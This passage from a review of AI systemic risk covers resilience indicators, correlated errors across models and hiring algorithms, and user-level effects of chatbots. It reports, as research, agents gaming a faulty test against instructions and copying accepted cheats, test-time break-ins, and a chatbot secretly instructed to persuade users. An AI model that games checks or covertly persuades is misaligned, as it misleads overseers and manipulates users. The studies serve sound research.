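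Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, in screening purchases of dangerous materials and in the government's own cybersecurity. But they gave no overall score, and they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed standard or results from other countries to compare it with.

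The parts also overlap, since a weak hospital system makes a country both more vulnerable and less able to cope. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if nobody responded, which would separate the two, but they judged this too hard to measure.

A bigger limitation is that the prototype covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks, the dangers that most concern supporters of the capability view. Gandhi and colleagues leave loss of skills, overreliance on AI and failures in financial markets for later work, so the framework cannot yet assess many of the risks that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important. It also describes a country at one moment, so it does not show whether recovery is getting slower from one shock to the next, which would be the warning sign under the accumulative hypothesis.

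Researchers could check whether the measurements predict how countries fare in real disruptions. The CrowdStrike failure, for example, hit many countries on the same day. The framework would deserve more trust if countries with better coping-capacity scores got hospitals and airports working again sooner, after adjusting for the number of machines each country lost.

### The framework applied to Microsoft

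In August 2026, Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* to study how a company that supplies AI agents affects the resilience of everyone else. They cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which says that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it. Schwarcz described much the same problem in banking.

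Simons and colleagues chose 16 indicators, based mainly on expert recommendations for managing the risks of AI agents. Four concern vulnerability, including how widely a company deploys agents and how much the agents may do without approval. Four concern coping, including whether customers can stop an agent quickly and review what it did. The other eight concern adaptation, including outside testing, public incident reports and limits set in advance on dangerous capabilities. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

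Microsoft's documents gave the most detail on resilience measures that fit its business, such as security products and a verifiable identity for each agent. They were weakest on firm commitments that might conflict with its commercial interests, such as compensating people harmed by an agent or ruling out certain capabilities. Microsoft requires further review of a model that reaches its "critical" level of risk, but does not rule out deploying it. The company also encourages customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", a shift that Simons and colleagues say makes society more vulnerable.

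These findings describe what Microsoft has published. The company may have safeguards it does not mention, or may not carry out those it describes. Simons and colleagues studied only one company. They have not yet tested whether independent readers would classify the passages the same way, and they do not know whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer incidents. They also write that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet their table lists checks that stop an agent's risky actions while it is running.

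Counting passages would be a poor way to rank companies. Limits on dangerous capabilities had the most passages, 25, although the company rules out very little. Another 15 were about "remediation", which mostly meant fixing computer systems and seldom meant making amends to people.

### The view against the events of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor make several testable predictions. They expect AI to be adopted slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and they call the adoption rate a key measure to watch. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

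AI use has spread quickly to more than a billion people, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If a billion people each used a chatbot for 15 minutes of a 40-hour week, that would be about 0.6% of their working time.

Although the hours people spend using AI are a good guide to its effects on output, they are a poor measure of some systemic risks. An employer may need only a few minutes to run a screening tool that decides who gets an interview. If many organizations rely on the same tools, their shared dependence could therefore become dangerous long before AI raises productivity much.

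AI agents have improved rapidly too. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. They agreed, however, that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods. Their theory allows for very fast progress at the first stage, so this evidence does not refute it.

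Organisations have changed more slowly. Simons and colleagues cite recent reports by three consultancies, which found that companies struggle to expand their use of agents more for organisational reasons than technical ones. The Microsoft documents they collected claim that 80% of the 500 largest US companies use agents, but that only 16% of AI users are redesigning their work around them. This resembles the early decades of factory electricity, though the evidence comes from consultancies and Microsoft, which profit from selling help with the transition. According to figures Kapoor and Narayanan take from the journalist Derek Thompson, economic growth was still average and US unemployment was below 5% in the spring.

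Other evidence from 2026 fits the view less well. Microsoft reports that its agents investigate 75% of incoming security incidents by themselves, which is heavy use in work where mistakes can do serious damage. The AI models that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer did so during testing, before customers had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a badly behaved system would fail in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions, but in these cases the tests themselves led to the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better defences would have prevented the break-ins, which is their case for resilience.

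In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) maintained that the framework of AI as a normal technology is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". The main candidate for such a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. He took that possibility seriously, but argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work, although jobs would change radically. He was still defending the framework in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

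His critics consider this exception important. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan's theory implies that even if AI research suddenly became ten times faster, hospitals, courts and factories would still take years to reorganise around the results. If they reorganised within months, the comparison with electricity would not hold.

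## Do AI systems fail together? Measuring correlated errors

Even if organisations adopt AI slowly, they may end up relying on tools that make the same mistakes. The view that danger comes from shared models depends on this happening often, which researchers can measure by giving many systems the same cases. There is also a theoretical reason to worry, even when the shared tool is better than what it replaces.

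### How a better tool can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a more accurate hiring algorithm can leave employers with worse staff overall. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a somewhat more accurate algorithm. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. Total welfare is the combined quality of the two people hired.

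Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer. Recruiters find the true order 40% of the time and otherwise rank at random. The algorithm finds it 43% of the time and otherwise also ranks at random.

| Ranking used by both firms | Expected value of first hire | Expected value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own recruiters | 7.00 | 5.20 | 12.20 |
| The shared algorithm | 7.15 | 5.00 | 12.15 |

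The algorithm improves the first hire but worsens the second. If the first firm misses the best candidate, the second firm's recruiters will pick that candidate 70% of the time. The shared ranking puts that candidate second only half the time, because a ranking that got first place wrong must have been random.

Neither firm gains by going back to its recruiters. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm can expect a hire worth 6.08 if it also uses the algorithm and 6.06 if it uses recruiters. If the rival uses recruiters, the firm can expect 6.22 with the algorithm and 6.10 with recruiters. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 6.08 each, although they would each get 6.10 if both used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

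The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though it leaves them worse off overall. But the loss may be small and the range of such algorithms narrow. In this example, the harm occurs only if the algorithm finds the true order between about 42.6% and 44% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do better to keep its recruiters. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion.

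### Counting shared failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how often real systems fail the same people, which they call outcome homogenisation:

outcome homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

If AI systems failed independently, the expected share of cases on which they all fail would be the product of their separate failure rates. Suppose two models err on 20% and 30% of cases, and err together on 15%. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the models fail together no more often than they would by chance.

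Bommasani and colleagues expected the ratio to rise when systems share components. Training on the same data reliably raised it on three datasets used to study fairness. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. Systems failed together more when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the shared model than when they retrained the whole model.

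Shared data is a problem partly because it may lack a whole group of people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of a small group of qualified applicants missing from the training sample. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject them all. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the chance of missing the group to under 1%. Retraining on the same sample cannot help, though it can help with errors that depend on random choices during training, because another run may get the case right.

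Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for shared failures in commercial AI systems. They used data from an earlier audit by Chen and colleagues of nine systems, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Each system recognised spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On each of eleven datasets, three rival systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

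When a system improved from one year to the next, the improvement did little for the people whom every system had failed. Cases that both competing systems had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct.

Toups and colleagues also compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease. The doctors' results were even more alike than the models', so replacing doctors with models would not necessarily make shared failures more common. But the models' results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, a difference that the doctors' results did not show.

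### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On the first leaderboard, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

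Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these similarities. If that pattern continues, buying the best model from each of several companies may add less diversity as the models improve. Some pairs with no publicly known connection also behaved almost identically. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

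Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms and independent random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because the firms would all interview the same people. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than a single model would, but far more than independent rankings would.

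Some of that 20% may be justified, because all the firms in each simulated market were filling the same job and should all reject an applicant with no relevant skills.

### Monoculture or hard questions?

The same difficulty affects the leaderboard results. Kim and colleagues calculated their chance figures as if every wrong answer were equally tempting, but exam writers try to include wrong answers that look right. Two models might therefore choose the same wrong answer because it is misleading, just as two students might without copying from each other.

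Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. Nikhil Garg had worked on the 2025 study and Raghavan on the 2021 theorem, so this was partly a check on their own field. Their point is easiest to see in the example of the two models that err on 20% and 30% of cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard:

| Cases | First model errs | Second model errs | Both err, if independent within each half |
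|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard half | 35% | 55% | 19.25% |
| All cases | 20% | 30% | 9.75% |

The models still err together on 15% of cases, but the expected rate rises from 6% to 9.75%, so the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. The excess over chance shrinks from 9 percentage points to 5.25, which means differences in difficulty explain about two fifths of the original excess.

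Jo and colleagues made this adjustment with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They applied it to each answer option separately to account for tempting wrong answers as well. On the same two leaderboards, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

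That doesn't prove the models are independent, because an adjustment can also remove the correlation produced by a real monoculture. With two models, an analyst could sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the first wrong, only the second wrong, and both wrong. Within each group, neither model's result varies, so the excess correlation is always zero. Jo and colleagues prove a general version for any number of models.

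When they analysed only OpenAI's models in their second experiment, the models seemed independent of each other, because any question that all of them got wrong looked hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. Researchers may therefore find less evidence of monoculture when the models available to them are more alike.

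They conclude that some monoculture exists on the leaderboard with more open models, where models group by developer rather than by the subjects they are good at. They could not tell whether it exists on the other leaderboard. They recommend that researchers decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of agreement to treat as normal, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

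Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one observer may be easy for another. They easily labelled the faces that all three commercial systems got wrong, which is a good reason not to excuse shared errors just because every system makes them.

Whether to adjust for case difficulty depends on what the measurement is for. The unadjusted 15% is the relevant figure for harm, because someone whom every system fails is harmed however difficult the case was. A regulator considering whether to make employers use different suppliers needs the adjusted figure, because changing supplier won't help if a case is hard for every available model.

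### A real hiring market

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022. For each job, a model compared the applicant's play with that of existing employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't. On average, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

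Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendations. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendations, compared with less than 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rates of the jobs concerned to calculate their baseline, which was also well below what they observed.

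Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to having one provider assess everybody.

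The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be about equally attractive. This removed most of the differences in quality that could make several employers reject the same person, and real applicants differ a great deal in quality. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of their applicants' quality, so they cannot say how many of the 4% deserved a recommendation.

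They could, however, ask pymetrics to run its models again. They had 495 models assess 939 applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. This suggests that many of the people rejected everywhere had applied to the wrong places. But applicants don't know which models would recommend them. If they applied to jobs similar to their actual choices, they would need about 25 applications to get the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

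Combining all the jobs also hid racial disparities. Across all applications, every racial group's recommendation rate passed the usual American test, under which a group's rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. But 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants.

### Do people pick up the models' errors?

Shared errors would spread further if people who consult AI adopted them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

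The 0.77 partly reflects how Spiro measured error, which was the forecast minus the outcome. All three models face the same outcome, so a surprising event gives all of them a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular bias.

To see whether the errors had passed to people, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the following months, the crowd's forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

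This is weak evidence that people resist AI's errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, so it covers only the first few months in which most people could have used ChatGPT. The models whose answers Spiro used came out later. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. A test on people who know less about a subject than the model does would be more informative.

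### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

In the studies so far, the systems worked separately. When AI agents can see each other's work, one agent's bad behaviour may cause another's. This is closer to one bank's failure causing others to fail than to a shock that hits all banks at once.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade them to write code just to pass the tests. Agents working alone broke that ban 7% of the time.

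Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a record of their teammates' work, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some agents cheated before they had any example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group whose instructions left it out.

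Catching the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

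Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. This suggests that mixing in more reliable models would help most if those models warned the others.

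The results may depend heavily on the model and the task. About 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In 84 trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the large networks. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly, so the temptation to cheat was stronger than in most work.

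Similar things have happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that copied fraudulent mathematical proofs from a shared library that automatically stored every proof the system had accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* covers an incident in which bad behaviour also seems to have spread through a message board, but the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the board's influence is unclear.

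A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have found a problem rate of 7%. Developers should therefore also test agents in teams, and be careful about what is marked as accepted in a shared record.

### Is monoculture bad?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan (2026) think critics have overstated the case. They begin with exclusion. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. When one firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up. Monoculture may change who misses out, but not how many do. The ten-employer example doesn't account for firms moving down the list in this way.

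Kim and colleagues' study partly supports this reply. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. The applicants who found work did best when every firm used the same model, because those it rated highly could choose among many offers. But the firms did worse, because they hired fewer of the candidates whom human judges had rated highest.

The reply holds only when the number of places is fixed, but many services have no such limit. If three diagnostic tools miss the same tumours, more patients go untreated than if one tool could catch what another missed. Lending falls in between, since a bank that finds more reliable borrowers can often make more loans. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that even in hiring, some searches may fail if every firm pursues the same few people.

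They also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. They doubt it, because they expect any decent algorithm to take account of new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics records give some reason for concern, though, because the company kept an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect every application the person made through pymetrics for most of a year.

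Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent judges together know more than one judge, which is why the second firm in the 2021 model benefits from using its own recruiters. But a single algorithm could combine all the judges' scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm chose the best staff, followed closely by separate algorithms and then by an ordinary shared algorithm. They admit that building the combined algorithm might cost too much, because someone would have to collect all the information that firms now gather separately.

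The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that a shared system may stop learning. Suppose the first few people hired from a little-known college do badly. A system that always picks the candidate who looks best will stop recommending the college's graduates, so it will get no evidence that the others are excellent. If employers keep separate records, some will probably hire good graduates early on and keep hiring from the college. A shared algorithm could deliberately try unfamiliar candidates, but each employer would rather others take that risk.

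Market forces partly limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a mathematical limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan cite a related result in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach on their own. That allows a large loss in the worst case, although they expect the usual loss to be much smaller. These limits concern the total quality of the people hired, so they do not protect a good candidate whom the shared algorithm keeps ranking last.

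The defence rebuts the claim that monoculture must increase unemployment, but it is much less convincing for medicine, speech recognition and other services where one person's success doesn't take a place from someone else.

### From test questions to markets and public services

Laboratory tests can show that two models tend to make the same mistakes, but not how often two organisations will. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the employers were all filling the same job and followed the model's ranking. Real employers want different things, write different instructions and sometimes overrule the software, all of which should make their decisions less alike. But real decisions could also be more alike than the tests suggest, because a leaderboard counts hundreds of models equally, while most organisations may use only a few of them. Employers may also share a model without knowing it, as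 happened with 42 pymetrics models that each served more than one company.

The pymetrics study is the best evidence that correlation persists in a real market, but it covers only screening recommendations, not what happened to applicants afterward. To show that correlated rejections kept people out of work, researchers would have to link rejections by several screening companies to employment records and compare these applicants with similar people whom human recruiters had assessed.

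Public services often have only one decision-maker, so someone whom a benefits office wrongly refuses cannot apply to another office and has to appeal instead. Suppose one model refuses 20% of valid claims, and the office reviews appeals with a second model that errs on 30% of valid claims. If their errors are independent, the review corrects 70% of the wrongful refusals. If both models err on the same 15% of valid claims, as in the earlier example, it corrects only 25%. The office could measure this overlap before buying the second model by running both on old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows.

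## Do small effects on users add up? Experiments, conversation data and long-term studies

Effects on people can take years to measure, whereas a benefits office can test two models on old claims and find out within days how often they make the same mistakes. The view that small harms could leave a society unable to recover assumes that effects on people accumulate. To check this, researchers have studied records of conversations, run randomised experiments and followed users for about a year.

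### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers instead measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results.

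| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user routinely leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | The user lets Claude make some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

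A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. With only four levels, this is a lenient test, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

The most common severe type was potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of use.

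If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assume for illustration, a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 severe conversations a day. But this total doesn't show how many people have such conversations, or how often. If each user has three conversations a day, the average user has 0.83 severe ones a year. If these were spread evenly across users, 57% of users would have at least one in a year. If they all came from 1% of users, each of those people would have about 83 a year. The second pattern is much more worrying as a cumulative harm, although it affects far fewer people. The study examined each conversation separately, so its results are consistent with either pattern.

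Conversations with the potential for harm also don't always cause it. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a partner may get one that expresses their feelings perfectly. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for signs of it in the same conversation, such as a user saying they had sent Claude's message and regretted it. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that users had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

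Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, even within the riskiest subjects. A change in which conversations people rate could produce the same rise. For example, users might rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 600 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves those complaints, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 50 make up about 7% of them instead of 5%. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

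Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. A company that trained its models to earn such ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers checked this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training. Picking the highest-scoring answers didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much.

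### Learning and professional skill

Conversation records cannot show what the same users would have believed or done without a chatbot. A randomised experiment can estimate this by giving AI to some people and not to others.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Türkiye who were practising mathematics. One group used an AI tutor that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor with instructions designed to protect learning, and the rest had no AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary tutor and 127% higher with the protective one than without AI. The researchers then took the tutors away and tested everyone. Students who had used the ordinary tutor scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the protective tutor largely prevented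 this loss.

The trial is good evidence that practice scores with AI are a poor guide to what students have learned, but much weaker evidence about whether effects add up over time. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it consisted of four 90-minute sessions at one school in autumn 2023. Students who used such a tutor for years might fall further behind, or they might learn from a bad exam result to use it differently.

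The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer periods of use. This is weak evidence against the idea that effects keep growing, but studies of different lengths also differ in their subjects, tools and tests, which could hide a trend.

There is less evidence on professional skill. In *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers’ AI Readiness*, trainee chemistry teachers who worked without AI designed better lessons than those who used it without guidance. Neither group improved significantly in critical thinking. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

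The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began to use AI support. If the decline continued at that rate, they would lose 22% of their ability in a year and 39% in two. If the drop was a one-time adjustment, they would stay 6% below where they started. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from one measurement before and one after, and the drop could also reflect other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

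*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) predicts that people who get used to ready-made answers will gradually lose both the skill and the motivation to work problems out for themselves. This is plausible, but testing it would require repeatedly measuring how well the same people work without AI.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

Experiments on political persuasion give a better idea of how long an effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models argue with people about British political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than a written message from the same model. This implies a total effect of about 10 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

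People in such experiments have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most users rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot trying to persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

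Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, although the smaller effect is uncertain enough that it could be zero.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. But people whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and their views didn't change any more.

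The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect either. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. This suggests that the effect fades quickly, though the researchers did not choose these groups at random.

Users of the modified chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they had used it about as much as the others. A company that pushed users harder would risk losing customers.

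This is the best evidence so far against the fear that hidden persuasion builds up steadily. But it covers only one issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot, so effects could be larger elsewhere. In a country with 10 million voters, a shift of even one percentage point would be 100,000 votes if everyone used the same chatbot and it pushed them all the same way. If half used a rival chatbot that pushed the other way, the effects could largely cancel out.

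### Companionship and loneliness

Many people talk to chatbots about their own lives far more often than about politics, so effects on relationships have more chances to build up. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal processing so that some people got a warm version designed to build a relationship with them and others got a cold, formal one.

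At first, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, users became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. However, most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may not be a steady trend. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health.

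Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied chatbots that readily agree with their users. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with one of several chatbots or used none. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with contact with other people at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one, but spent just as much time with others. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family, but this shift appeared early and then stayed about the same.

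Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended.

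An effect of this size would move a typical person from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile, which few people would notice, but it could still matter across a large population. If 5% of people were very lonely and AI raised everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 6.1%, assuming loneliness follows a bell curve. Among 100 million users, that would be roughly 1.1 million more very lonely people.

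It is too early to apply the result so widely. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues also found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving it up, as one would expect if the effect builds up over years. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and people who used ChatGPT more each day did not benefit more.

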